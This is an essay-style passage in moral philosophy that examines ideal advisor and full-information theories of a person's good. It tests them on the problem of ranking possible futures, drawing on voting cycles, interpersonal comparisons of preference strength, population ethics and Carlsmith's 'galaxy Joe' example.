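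It may help that Railton's advisor considers what to want if he were in the actual person's position. But this requires him to set aside his own position, and Railton conceded that he may not be able to. A better answer is that judgements of this kind are inconsistent. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so the same life can look terrible to someone who has come down to it and wonderful to someone who has come up to it. An advisor must correct for this if her wants are to rank lives consistently, and she would then see improvements to Ines's life as the large gains they would be for Ines. This correction does not seem ad hoc in the way Enoch complained about, because the reason for it is consistency, not stopping the advisor from recommending death.

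The claim that the advisor would want Ines to rise to the advisor's own level is less convincing. Philosophers can imagine changing Ines into a fully informed being, but nobody can offer her that change, so the advisor would have to want the best life among those she can have.

### An advisor with no character of her own

Even a sane advisor with a perfect memory needs some basis for preferring one life to another. In her 1995 article, Rosati argues that an advisor who had enough information about all the options at once still could not judge them, though she observes that people often think they could judge their own options well with such information.

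Norlin argues that choosing between lives is unlike choosing between ice creams. Someone who picks licorice over peach keeps the tastes she had before, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is deciding which sensibilities to cultivate and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a certain sort of person. An advisor who appreciated both would have to be a kind of chameleon, with no independent personality that could prefer one life to the other.

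Ines's advisor, for example, needs patience and reverence to appreciate the convent, and an appetite for risk to appreciate the restaurant. She will probably choose the convent if she judges as the nun would, and the restaurant if she judges as the cook would. The advisor might instead keep Ines's present character, but at nineteen Ines may not have the patience or the nerve that these lives require.

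In a related passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel says people can value things as they do largely because of the limits that idealization removes. They value a loyal friend partly because they cannot foresee when they will need help, and they choose one career with some seriousness partly because they will not get to try the others. An advisor who foresees everything and has tried everything might not see much point in either.

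Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an advisor to be impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficult problems. Real people sometimes manage a small part of what the advisor has to do. A woman who left a convent at forty-five and then ran a restaurant for twenty years may understand both lives well and have a definite view about which was better. Her character changed, but she did not lose it, so a defender of Railton can plausibly say that an advisor could have a character from which to prefer one life. But her view probably depends a good deal on the order in which she lived them, and a woman who went from a restaurant to a convent might have a different one. Many different characters therefore seem equally eligible for the advisor.

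### An advisor who knows what she will do

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that nobody could both know everything and be perfectly rational. The argument has three premises:

1. If a person is certain that she will do something, and her certainty rests on something other than her own deliberation, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
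3. An omniscient agent is certain, on grounds other than her own deliberation, of everything she will do.

The grounds for certainty matter. A woman who has decided to mow the lawn may be certain that she will, and this causes no problem because her certainty comes from her decision. But suppose she knows the state of her brain and the laws of neuropsychology so completely that she can work out that she will mow the lawn. It is hard to see what she would be doing if she asked herself whether to mow it.

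One might object that this is fatalism, because the fact that she will mow the lawn does not imply that she has to, and she could still decide to read a book. Baker answers that an omniscient and rational agent would have to reason like a fatalist. She is certain that she will mow the lawn, and that she will do so only because she decides to. She can't rationally revise these beliefs, because she knows that any evidence against them is misleading. While she remains certain that she will mow, she can't rationally decide to read instead, so reading is not open to her. Ordinary people avoid this because they can be wrong about themselves. Someone who expects, from long experience, that she won't finish a paper without a deadline can still sit down and try.

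Baker directs the argument at theories that, like Michael Smith's, explain all reasons for action by the choices of an ideal agent, and takes no position on whether it also refutes Railton's account of a person's good. A defender of Railton could say that an advisor who forms wants about Ines's life need not deliberate about the advisor's own actions. Baker replies to a similar defence of Smith that the advisor is only a better-informed version of the person advised. To advise her in every situation, the advisor has to know what she would do if she became fully informed, which amounts to knowing what the advisor would do. This will hardly ever matter to Ines, who will never be fully informed, but it could matter more to people considering a future in which they would vastly enhance their own minds.

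A better reply for Brandt's and Railton's theories seems to be that a person can want something without deliberating. Someone who learns that the pie contains cherries, and that she is allergic to them, may simply stop wanting it. Baker grants that a theory may escape the argument if it requires only that a person's desires survive full information. He adds that such a theory faces the worry that information changes desires without improving them, which is Loeb's complaint about full-information theories in general.

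A defender could also let the advisor set aside what she knows about her own choices. Baker thinks this makes sense only when the knowledge is irrelevant or misleading, as when a teacher ignores his students' taste in music when marking their essays. If the right answer is by definition whatever a fully informed agent would choose, nothing she knows can mislead her, because there is no separate right answer for it to lead her away from.

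Baker also considers making the advisor slightly less than perfect. The advisor might not know her own future choices, or be unable to control her motives by reflection, or deliberate in a double-minded way despite what she knows. These three advisors could want different things, and Baker doubts that we can say which is the least irrational. For one person's good, though, there seems to be a reason to prefer the advisor who doesn't know her own future choices. On Sobel's later rationale for idealizing, the advisor needs whatever helps her understand the options, and knowing her conclusion in advance wouldn't help her understand life in the convent. Baker's argument therefore seems less damaging to ideal advisor theories of a person's good than the objections about acquaintance.

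### Too many voices

Even if we put the order of experiences aside, Ines will have many advisors. Her outlook will change as she gets older, so her informed self at nineteen, at forty and at seventy may want different lives for her. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Following only the advisor from one age would be arbitrary, and combining the advisors' wants would require a rule. Full information might not make them agree, because differences between young and old people do not seem to be mainly differences in information. Campbell expects his judges to agree about satisfaction, but only because he thinks there are facts about it. He admits that if there were no such facts, he would know of no adequate solution.

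In 2009 Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is true could imagine a parliament in which delegates for the different theories bargain and vote. Others have adapted the idea to versions of a single person. Each delegate is Ines as she would be if she developed from a different starting point along a different path, and they vote and trade until they settle on a life for her. Each delegate has to live only one life, so none needs amnesia. But if a person can judge some lives only by living them, no delegate can compare all the options, and a delegate may misjudge every life except her own.

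This version of the parliament was meant to help a future AI estimate what someone would want, as part of a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. A rough answer might be enough for that. Ines would probably learn something about herself from hearing how her parliament voted. But an ideal advisor theory defines what is good for her, and it would be strange if that depended on details of the voting procedure.

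For example, suppose Ines could also become a schoolteacher, and that nine delegates rank the three lives. Four prefer the convent, then teaching, then the restaurant. Three prefer the restaurant, then teaching, then the convent. The other two prefer teaching, then the restaurant, then the convent. If each delegate votes for one life, the convent wins with four votes, even though the other five delegates prefer both alternatives to it. If each delegate gives two points to her favourite and one to her next choice, teaching wins with eleven points against eight for each of the others. Most people would think the points system fairer, but nobody would think that Ines's good changes with the voting rule. Someone also has to decide who sits in the parliament. If most of the lives open to Ines would drive her mad, most delegates chosen at random would be mad.

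In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) takes up the related problem of how to choose rationally when one's values may change. In one of his cases, Aneri must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, and given these values she would find police work frustrating. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her with her present values. In another case, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she had not written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had.

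Pettigrew proposes that people in such situations use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. We could average the scores of Ines's two advisors in the same way. With equal weights, the convent averages 5.5 points and the restaurant 6.5. This 1-point difference is the same as the difference between the fresh scores, because the two order effects cancel out. The convent scores higher only if the advisor who started there has more than two thirds of the weight.

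This works because each life loses the same amount when it comes later. Suppose the restaurant loses 5 points after the convent, because getting used to quiet makes noise harder to bear, and the convent loses only 1 point after the restaurant. With equal weights, the convent now wins by 6.5 to 5.5, although the restaurant still has the higher fresh score. Averaging also requires that 7 points from an advisor with the nun's tastes mean the same as 7 points from one with the cook's, and Pettigrew devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible. A person making a decision can perhaps choose weights that reflect how much she cares about her different selves. But if the average is supposed to define her good, we need to explain what makes one set of weights correct, and we can't appeal to what an advisor would want, since the advisors may disagree about the weights too.

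A more recent proposal lets the actual person choose her advisor. Since all of Ines's informed selves are equally informed and equally rational, none has automatic authority over her. What is good for her is what the self she would choose to trust, if she knew about them all, would want. That self is a kind of trustee, with discretion to pursue her interests. This fits the way people sometimes think about large decisions, for example when someone turns down a job because she dislikes the person she would have to become to do it well. It also partly meets Rosati's demand that a person care about her advisor's wants, since people are more likely to listen to an advisor they chose.

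It may seem odd to let ignorant people choose between their informed selves, when their ignorance was the reason for consulting those selves. Defenders of the proposal reply that ignorance does little harm at this stage, because information and reasoning have already removed the bad options and the remaining choice is up to the person. But Ines has lived neither as a nun nor as a cook. If a person can judge some lives only by living them, she is in no better position to choose between the selves who favour these lives than between the lives themselves. She is likely to choose whichever self she now finds more attractive. Similarly, the woman who is horrified by the bliss future and the man who is enchanted by it would each choose an informed self who shares their reaction.

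The remaining reply is that some lives are incomparable. If Ines's informed selves divide between the convent and the restaurant, perhaps neither life is better for her. Sobel assumes that a theory of well-being should compare any two lives, but that may be too much to ask. A definition of baldness that specified an exact number of hairs would be less plausible for its precision. Similarly, when people agonise for years over two very different lives, there may be no fact about which is better for them.

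I think this is the best of the replies, although it makes the theory less useful for the decisions that people most want help with. The theorist also still has to say which advisors count. For almost anything, there is probably some sequence of experiences that would lead a version of Ines to want it, and if every version counts, hardly any two lives will be comparable. The theorist could exclude advisors whose experiences drove them mad or left them addicted, but he can't justify this by saying that they want things that are bad for Ines.

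### Living the lives of everyone in a future

So far the advisor has had to know only the lives that one person might lead. But the value of a future presumably depends, at least in part, on how good the lives in it are for the people who live them. If a person can judge some lives only by living them, an advisor who compares the three futures may have to live as their inhabitants do. Suppose the familiar future lasts a million years and has ten billion people at any time, each living for a hundred years, so that it contains a hundred trillion lives. The definition can give the advisor enough time to live them all, but even ten lives can be lived in more than three million different orders, and each order might leave her wanting something different. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, but at the end she would remember a hundred trillion outlooks at once, and it is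 very hard to imagine what character she would have then.

The advisor might not need to live every life, because many of them will be similar. A few thousand well-chosen lives might tell her most of what she needs to know about the familiar future. One life might be enough for the bliss future, since its minds are uniform. So the premise about acquaintance makes a future easier to judge the more alike its inhabitants are, but this doesn't count in favour of the bliss future. The opaque future is much harder to sample, because the advisor would have to become one of the enhanced minds to live even one of its lives.

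Sampling already weakens the premise, because the advisor infers what most lives are like from the few she has lived and from reports of how the others differ. Ordinary judgements rely on reports even more. A woman who has never missed a meal can know that a future with frequent famines would be worse, other things being equal, than one without them. If she had to live through a famine to know this, hardly anyone could judge any future. The premise is more plausible when the lives are very unlike any the judge has known, or when two lives are close in value.

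Limiting the premise in this way also weakens Sobel's objections in the case of one person. Ines's advisor could judge most lives from reports and a modest amount of experience, and only some comparisons, perhaps including the one between the convent and the restaurant, would remain open. But the limited premise still covers the bliss future. Nobody has known anything like its inhabitants' lives, so an advisor would probably have to feel the bliss to know how good it is.

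Sobel's other premise, that one life can spoil a person's judgement of another, then becomes a serious problem. Suppose one advisor lives in the familiar future and then in the bliss future, and another does the reverse. In Ines's case, the two orders led to opposite advice, but here both advisors may well prefer the bliss. The advisor who experiences the bliss second may find it undiminished, since it is engineered to feel wonderful whatever came before. The other advisor may find friendship, music and good health flat after the bliss, and prefer the bliss even if the familiar future would have had the higher fresh score. Their agreement would not show that the bliss future was better, because a sufficiently intense pleasure could produce that agreement simply by making everything else seem flat afterwards.

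## From one person's good to the value of a whole future

Suppose an advisor could live any number of lives without any of them spoiling her judgement of the others, and she wanted Ines to enter the convent. On an ideal advisor theory, the convent would then be better for Ines. But the restaurant might give a dozen people work and a whole town somewhere to eat, so things might still go better overall if Ines cooked. To rank futures, we need to consider everyone in them. The definition of an ideal advisor does not settle whose wants count, how to weigh one person's wants against another's, or what to say about people who will exist only if a certain future comes about.

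### How Railton and Brandt get to moral rightness

Railton builds his account of moral rightness on his account of a person's good. He observes that moral judgements mostly concern cases where several people's interests are at stake, and that the strongest person's interests do not automatically take priority. He therefore identifies rightness with what is rational from a "social point of view". An act is right to the degree that it approximates what it would be rational to approve given full and vivid information and equal weight for the interests of everyone potentially affected.

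Suppose two travellers have one bottle of water between them. Lonnie is dehydrated but craves milk and doesn't want the water. His companion is well and wants it to rinse his sunglasses. If we went by what they actually want, the companion should have it. On Railton's account Lonnie should, because he has an interest in clear liquids that he doesn't know about, and it matters more than clean sunglasses. Railton adds up everyone's interests and favours whatever serves them best overall. He distinguishes this view from classical utilitarianism because he doesn't assume that all interests reduce to a single good such as happiness.

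This is close to a ranking of futures. We could say that one future is better than another if it better serves the interests of everyone affected, and Railton says that his argument about rightness may extend to moral value. The proposal also avoids a problem for Rosati's requirement, which on one reading implied that the familiar future could not be good if everyone in 1300 had been an ascetic like Maud. Railton does not require what is right to appeal to anyone. He thinks it can be true that someone ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of her aims or interests.

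However, the equal counting does not follow from full information. Like Sidgwick's equal concern, it is a separate assumption, which Railton adopts because he thinks it captures what is distinctive about moral judgement. He accepts that what is rational for an individual may conflict with what is rational from the social point of view. Needing a separate assumption is hardly an objection to his view, since anyone who wants to rank futures has to assume something of the kind. But much of the ranking depends on it. For example, it implies that a future is good only if it is good for the individuals affected. If the makers of the opaque future built something magnificent that was good for none of them, it would add nothing to that future's value.

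Railton also describes how societies might learn what is right. When a society ignores the interests of some group, its members tend to become discontented and press for recognition, as people did in rebellions against the feudal estates and in movements for the vote. The process is uneven and sometimes goes backwards, but a society can learn from it, much as Lonnie can learn from his bad stomach to avoid milk. Railton concedes in a footnote that children and future generations cannot press their own case. Others have to do it for them, which happens when people come to treat the interests of children and future generations as part of their own, as a person does with the interests of her later self. Parents readily do this for their children, but it is much harder to do for the inhabitants of the bliss future. So even if present norms serve present people fairly well, that is little evidence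 that they serve people in the distant future well.

In *Is Ethics a Science?* (Brandt 1980), Brandt approaches rightness through moral codes, which he describes as instruments of social control, like legal systems, that we should judge by their effects. He suggests that when people ask whether an act is right, they may want to know only whether it would be permitted by a code that they themselves would support for society if they were fully informed and rational. He thinks such people would reject a code that made them feel guilty about enjoying themselves on the Sabbath, because the guilt would cause suffering to no purpose. They would support one that made people feel guilty about assault, theft and letting others go hungry.

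In another formulation, Brandt specified that people choose the code for a society in which they believe they or their children will spend their lives. This clause explains why even fairly selfish people would support a rule against theft, since any of them might be robbed. But it gives them no stake in the distant future. Suppose a town could save money by burying poisonous waste in drums that will last four hundred years. Neither the people choosing the code nor their children will drink the water once the drums leak. Their children will care about their own children, and so on down the generations, but the code depends on what the choosers want, and a woman's concern for her daughter does not commit her to caring about her daughter's descendants sixteen generations later. The three futures are much further away than that, so people who cared only about themselves and their children could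 be indifferent between a code that led to the familiar future and one that led to the bliss future.

Brandt could bring distant people back in by supposing that the choosers are benevolent. In a passage quoted in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, he says that a perfectly benevolent rational person will most support the system that will "maximize the expectable happiness of all sentient creatures". This includes everyone who will ever feel anything. But Piper argues in *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that the chooser's benevolence, rather than her cognitive psychotherapy, then explains her choice. Piper seems to be right, and this matters for the three futures. If the aim is to maximise happiness, the bliss future beats a familiar future of the same size, and we never need to ask what informed people would want.

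A code also ranks ways of behaving rather than courses of history. A comet that nobody could deflect would make history go worse if it destroyed the familiar future in its second century, even if everyone had followed the best possible code. Railton's account therefore seems the better starting point for ranking futures, provided we can say whose interests it covers.

### Whose advisors count

Starting with the people alive now, who exist and have to make the choice, gives little help in ranking distant futures, because Railton counts interests and these people have very few interests in what happens after they die. For example, the retired teacher's wish for the familiar future is mostly not part of her own good, so on Railton's account her advisor has little to say about a future that begins in five hundred years.

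We could instead count everything that informed people would want for history as a whole, including what they would want for others. This gives present people a say, but it counts some people's good more than once. Suppose a man and a woman are equally ill, and only one can be treated. The man has nine relatives whose advisors all want him to recover, and the woman has no family or friends. If we count these wants, his recovery counts ten times and hers once. Few people think that someone's good matters more because the person has a large family.

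The inhabitants of different futures have much more at stake, but they may disagree with each other in a way that leaves no neutral judge. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes this problem for one person. A philosopher has to choose between teaching in Oxford and being a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. In another case, if someone marries, he will adopt such high standards for marriage that he will wish he were single, but if he stays single, he will keep his easier standards and wish he were married.

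A similar problem arises when we compare the inhabitants of two futures instead of one person's two possible selves. The inhabitants of the familiar and bliss futures would probably each prefer their own, as in the fiddler's case. The two populations could also envy each other, as when settlers on a harsh frontier long for comfort and their comfortable descendants long for the frontier. The problem is harder for futures because the philosopher who becomes a fiddler remains the same man, whereas the familiar and bliss futures may have no inhabitants in common.

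Bykvist agrees that full information can remove the conflict when someone wants a thing only on condition that he will go on wanting it. The unmarried man, for example, might stop wanting to marry if he knew that he would dislike marriage. But ideals are not usually conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he will by then have become dishonest and content with it. A farmer might want his descendants to keep the farm only if they enjoy farming, but want them to be kind whether or not they care about kindness. He would still want them to be kind if he learned that they would be happily cruel.

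Another way out is to let the people who turn out to exist set the standard. Bykvist points out that if the philosopher goes to Oxford, his actual preferences will make Oxford better, and if he goes to Sweden, they will make Sweden better. He cannot use this to decide, because he would have to know which life he will choose before he could know which is better. People deciding between the familiar and bliss futures would have the same problem, since each future would be better if it came about. We could instead always use the preferences of people alive now. That standard would be stable, but it would judge the bliss future by the tastes of people who will never live there, and a preference theory is supposed to respond to the preferences of those whose lives are at issue.

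Bykvist concludes that each possible self should judge only the life it leads. To compare life in Oxford with the fiddler's life, we should ask how strongly the philosopher would favour each if he were living it. We can illustrate a surprising consequence of this with two more futures, one austere and one rich, and Bykvist's own numbers. A positive number means that people favour a life, a negative number that they disfavour it, and zero that they are indifferent.

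| | Attitude to life in the austere future | Attitude to life in the rich future |
|---|---|---|
| People of the austere future | 0 | −2 |
| People of the rich future | 8 | 6 |

Both populations prefer life in the austere future, but the austere people are indifferent to their own lives, while the rich people like theirs. If preferences determine which life is better, life in the austere future is better. But if a life is good only when the person living it favours it, then only the rich people have good lives, and a good life can't be worse than one that is not good. Bykvist shows that a desire theory cannot accept both claims, and he gives up the one about preferences. He seems right to do so, at least about what is good for the people concerned. It would be odd to tell the rich people that their lives are worse than those of people who are indifferent to their own, merely because the rich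 people admire austerity.

On this view, the horror that some present people feel at the bliss future does not count against the lives in it. But the view makes the designers' power over tastes even more important. If they can build minds that favour their own lives with a strength of 100, while ordinary people favour theirs with a strength of only 8, the engineered minds will have the best lives almost whatever those lives contain. Bykvist leaves room for a further condition, since his comparison assumes that the lives are equally desirable in other respects. A subjectivist who thinks that wants ground value cannot add such a condition.

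### A majority that goes in a circle

Suppose that we have somehow agreed whose advisors count. They may not all want the same future, so we need a way of combining their wants. Three people, Dara, Emil and Farah, each have a fully informed advisor. Dara's advisor cares most about ordinary human relationships, then about pleasure. Emil's cares most about avoiding suffering, and knows that the minds in the opaque future have stopped suffering, while people in the familiar future still grieve. Farah's cares about achievement, of which there is a lot in the opaque future, some in the familiar future, and none in the bliss future. Their rankings are as follows:

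- Dara's advisor: familiar, bliss, opaque.
- Emil's advisor: bliss, opaque, familiar.
- Farah's advisor: opaque, familiar, bliss.

If the advisors vote on each pair of futures, the familiar future beats the bliss future, with Dara's and Farah's advisors in favour. The bliss future beats the opaque future, with Dara's and Emil's advisors in favour. But the opaque future beats the familiar one, with Emil's and Farah's advisors in favour. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each advisor's ranking is consistent.

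If we held the votes in sequence, whichever future we kept back until the last round would win. If we first compare the familiar and bliss futures, the familiar future goes through and then loses to the opaque one. If we first compare the bliss and opaque futures, the bliss future goes through and then loses to the familiar one. It is hard to believe that the value of a future depends on the order of the votes. Giving two points to each advisor's favourite and one to their second choice would not help either, since every future would get three points.

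A similar circle can arise within one life. Bykvist describes three possible selves, each with a consistent ranking of three lives. Their preferences produce a circle if we count one life as better than another whenever the selves who would lead those two lives both prefer it. In both cases, other procedures for combining rankings also run into trouble. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet four modest conditions for every possible set of rankings. The rule must give a consistent ordering, follow everyone's preference when they all agree, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result.

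### Comparing how much people want things

Rankings leave out how much each person cares, so we might do better by adding up strengths of preference. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla 2009) explains a standard method for measuring these within one person. We give the person's best option a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0, and use gambles to place everything else. Suppose Dara's advisor is indifferent between the bliss future for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the familiar future and a 40% chance of the opaque one. The bliss future then scores 0.6 for her. These scores measure the size of a benefit only if she chooses gambles to maximize expected benefit, an assumption that some philosophers and economists dispute.

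Suppose the three advisors' scores come out like this:

| | Familiar | Bliss | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dara's advisor | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Emil's advisor | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Farah's advisor | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The familiar future now wins, and there is no circle. But this result assumes that the gap between best and worst is equally large for all three people, and nothing in their choices shows that it is. If Emil cares 20% more than the others about which future comes about, we should multiply his scores by 1.2, and the bliss future then beats the familiar future by 1.8 points to 1.7. If Farah cares three times as much as the others, the opaque future wins with 3.3 points, against 3.1 for the familiar future and 1.6 for the bliss future. Multiplying all of someone's scores by the same number does not change any choice that person would make, even between gambles,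 so any of the three futures can win while every advisor's preferences stay the same.

We could stipulate that everyone's best option scores 1 and everyone's worst scores 0. Sevilla calls this the zero-one rule and objects that it has absurd results. Suppose two men both have the option they would choose over any other, but one is depressed and the other is quite happy. The rule implies that they are equally well off, because it considers only their choices. A man can be depressed even with his best option, since he may have no good options.

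The zero-one rule also makes the result depend on which options we include. Suppose we add a fourth future in which human beings painlessly die out next year. Emil's advisor cares so much about suffering that she thinks this no better and no worse than the familiar future. Farah's advisor ranks it equal to the bliss future, because neither contains any achievement. So their scores for the other futures stay the same. But Dara's advisor thinks extinction far worse than anything else on the list. With extinction at 0, her scores might become 1 for the familiar future, 0.96 for the bliss future and 0.9 for the opaque one. The totals are then 1.7, 1.96 and 2.2, so adding an option that nobody favours moves the opaque future from last place to first.

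It is very hard to accept that strengths of preference in different people cannot be compared at all. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) describes a case in which Donald gives five dollars to pay for a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region. Donald loses far less than the child can expect to gain. If no such comparisons were true, we could assess almost no policy that helped some people and made others worse off. But a preference theory starts with a separate ranking for each person, and it is not obvious what in these rankings could make it true that Donald loses less.

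Railton's account of rightness needs an answer to this. He assumes that people with full and vivid information would largely agree on, for example, whether getting the water as Lonnie would matter more to them than getting clean sunglasses as his companion. He points out that we rely on a weaker version of this assumption whenever we choose between options that would leave us with different desires, as the fiddler does.

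Harsanyi had already proposed that people have preferences of this kind, which philosophers call extended preferences. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. On Harsanyi's view, each also has a preference between eating meat as Makena, with her tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. If everyone would rather be Makena with her meat than Laurence with his fish, we can say she is better off. We could work out how much better off from people's preferences about gambles between such situations. To compare the familiar and bliss futures, we would ask people whether they would rather be a certain person in the familiar future or a certain mind in the bliss future, with that mind's appetite for pleasure in place of their own present tastes.

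Greaves and Lederman answer the objection that nobody can have a preference like this because Makena could not possibly have been Laurence. They argue that people have attitudes about who they are as well as about what the world is like. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, Perry notices that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar, and only later realises that it is him. He has then learned something about his own place in the world. Makena's preference can also be about her place in the world, and she can have it while knowing who she is, just as a sick person who knows that she will not recover can prefer to be well. This seems a good defence of the claim that extended preferences make sense.

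A harder question is whether different people share the same extended preferences. Harsanyi thought they would, because differences in taste have causes. Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life with adventurous tastes, and another a quiet life with quiet tastes. He thought that if we added the upbringing and genes that produced those tastes to the description of each life, both people would rank the lives alike. The philosopher John Broome objected with the case of Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Olga would rather be an academic who loves academic life than a banker who loves money, even if the description included the upbringing that made the banker love money. Neil would prefer to be the banker, so the two still disagree, even though the causes of their tastes explain why.

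The horrified woman and the enchanted man probably differ in the same way. She could know that the minds in the bliss future love their lives, and how engineers gave them that love, and still prefer to be someone who has a sister to quarrel with. If extended preferences differ, we have to combine them, which brings back the problem Arrow identified.

Greaves and Lederman also describe a pattern of preferences that causes trouble even when people agree on some comparisons. We can fill it in with Olga and Neil. Suppose that both think it would be better to be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, because she would earn more, and better to be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic, because he would have the better library. Olga prefers academic life for herself, and Neil prefers banking for himself. A preference theorist will want to say that Olga's preferences settle which of her own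 lives is better, that Neil's settle which of his is better, and that where the two agree, their agreement settles the matter. But then:

1. Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
2. Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because both think so.
3. Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
4. Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because both think so.

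So Olga the academic and Neil the academic are each better off than the other. We could avoid this contradiction by requiring people who imagine being Neil to accept Neil's own ranking of Neil's lives. But Greaves and Lederman point out that the ordinary idea of full information and rationality doesn't require this, since Olga's ranking of the four lives is consistent and need not rest on any mistake.

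Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences do not save the preference theory. A theory built on them will conflict with what people prefer for their own lives, leave many comparisons between people open, or take on odd commitments about how preferences make things better. A defender of ideal advisors could perhaps accept that many comparisons are open and settle for a partial ranking. That is better than nothing, but it would be a serious loss if the theory did not imply that the child gains more than Donald loses.

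As Bykvist notes, we can rank a life that someone favours above one that someone else would detest without measuring how strongly either feels. This lets us rank all three futures above one full of people who hate their lives, but it doesn't let us rank the three against each other. Sevilla suggests comparing attitudes through the brain states that correspond to them. That might work for Dara, Emil and Farah, whose brains are much alike. It is less promising for the minds in the bliss and opaque futures, because engineers may have built them very differently.

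### People who would exist in only one of the futures

The examples so far have mostly compared fixed groups of people. Greaves and Lederman assume for simplicity that every person exists in every possible history they consider, and Bykvist sets aside cases in which someone never exists. But the three futures could not all contain the same people. Any policy with large effects changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries two different policies will have produced entirely different people. The designers of the bliss future would also create minds that could not have come about by chance.

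This makes Railton's phrase "all potentially affected" ambiguous. If it covers only people whom a choice makes better or worse off than they would otherwise have been, then choosing the bliss future over the familiar one affects no one in either, because the people in each would not exist in the other. Their interests would not count, and from the social point of view it would not matter which future we chose. This is clearly wrong, since the same reasoning would apply to a future in which everyone was in constant agony. So we have to count the interests of people who will exist only if we make a certain choice.

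If a mind exists only in the bliss future, its advisor can compare the lives it might lead, and may want it to have the most intense pleasures available. Bykvist makes a related point about a child whom a couple might have conceived but did not. We can compare two lives she might have led, but only if we consult the preferences she would have had, and not just those of actual people. It is less clear that an advisor can want the mind to exist rather than not. If it never exists, it is not badly off, and its absence disappoints no one. Bykvist notes that some philosophers think existing can be better for someone than not existing, even though we can't make a person better off by creating her.

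It would be a mistake to let the advisors vote, even if they all want the people they advise to exist. The familiar future described earlier contains a hundred trillion people over a million years. If each possible person's advisor had a vote and supported the future in which that person exists, the inhabitants of the familiar future would outnumber the eight billion people now alive by 12,500 to one. A larger future would win regardless of its other features, as long as the people in it were glad to be alive.

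We might instead use Bykvist's proposal and ask how strongly each inhabitant would favour her own life. If we can compare these strengths, we can add or average them. Suppose the bliss future has only a trillion minds, because each needs a great deal of energy, while a crowded future has an enormous number of people whose lives they only just prefer to nothing.

| Future | Number of lives | Strength with which each person favours her life | Total | Average |
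|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 trillion | 8 | 800 trillion | 8 |
| Bliss | 1 trillion | 100 | 100 trillion | 100 |
| Crowded | 10,000 trillion | 0.1 | 1,000 trillion | 0.1 |

Ranking futures by their total puts the crowded future first, and ranking them by their average puts the bliss future first. The total ranking implies that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a large population of excellent ones, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The average ranking is also problematic, because it implies that a future containing one ecstatic mind would be better than one containing a hundred trillion long, healthy and free lives, if that mind favoured its life a little more than each of the others favoured theirs.

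An advisor cannot tell us which method is right, because her wants concern what is good for the person she advises. The advisor of someone in the familiar future may want that person to have good friends and interesting work. Whether a trillion other people should exist elsewhere, with friends and work of their own, has almost nothing to do with that person's good.

Adding up also requires a zero point, which designers could exploit. People prefer not having a headache to having one. If getting what one prefers were always a benefit, every hour without a headache would make a person's life better, and Bykvist notes that we could benefit people by giving them more aversions and never triggering them. Designers could create a trillion minds that dreaded the sound of a trumpet, keep them in silence, and claim to have produced an enormous amount of good. Bykvist answers that most of us are merely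 neutral about not having a headache, and that only what we positively favour is good for us. Untriggered aversions would then not count as benefits, but designers could still make minds that positively loved silence.

We can also ask what an informed person would choose if she imagined being anyone at all, but these extended preferences rank futures differently depending on whom she imagines she might be. If she imagines an equal chance of being each person who exists in a future, she can expect 8 from the familiar future, 100 from the bliss future and 0.1 from the crowded one, so she chooses by the average. If she instead imagines an equal chance of being each of 10,000 trillion possible people, some of whom may never exist, she chooses by the total. All of them exist in the crowded future, so she can expect 0.1 from it. She has a 1% chance of existing in the familiar future and can expect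 0.08, and a 0.01% chance of existing in the bliss future and can expect 0.01.

The second calculation also assigns 0 to not existing, a value that does not come from anyone's extended preferences. An extended preference compares being one person in a certain history with being another person in the same history or a different one. Not existing is not a way of being anyone, so these preferences do not rank it. Full information does not determine which of the two lotteries the person choosing should imagine, either. She could know every fact about all three futures and still have to decide whether the people she might turn out to be should include those who never live.

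## Futures that present people cannot understand

Farah's advisor ranked the opaque future first of the three because its makers achieve so much. But those makers pursue goods that present people have no concepts for, so the advisor has to grasp something that Farah can't. We can stipulate that it does, since the definition of an ideal advisor allows any amount of knowledge. But this leaves open what sort of mind the advisor would have, and why Farah should care what it wants.

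### Galaxy Joe and the puppies

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks people often treat full information as a small addition to an ordinary human being, as if someone could acquire it by reading and travelling a lot. He guesses that a fully informed mind would be more like a god, with far more memory and capacity to represent things than any human has. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which he calls "galaxy Joe".

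Galaxy Joe shows Joe his ideal world. It consists of very complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe admits he can't explain the appeal. He says warily that it is kind of like happiness, and he mentions abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can see why that would be nice. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

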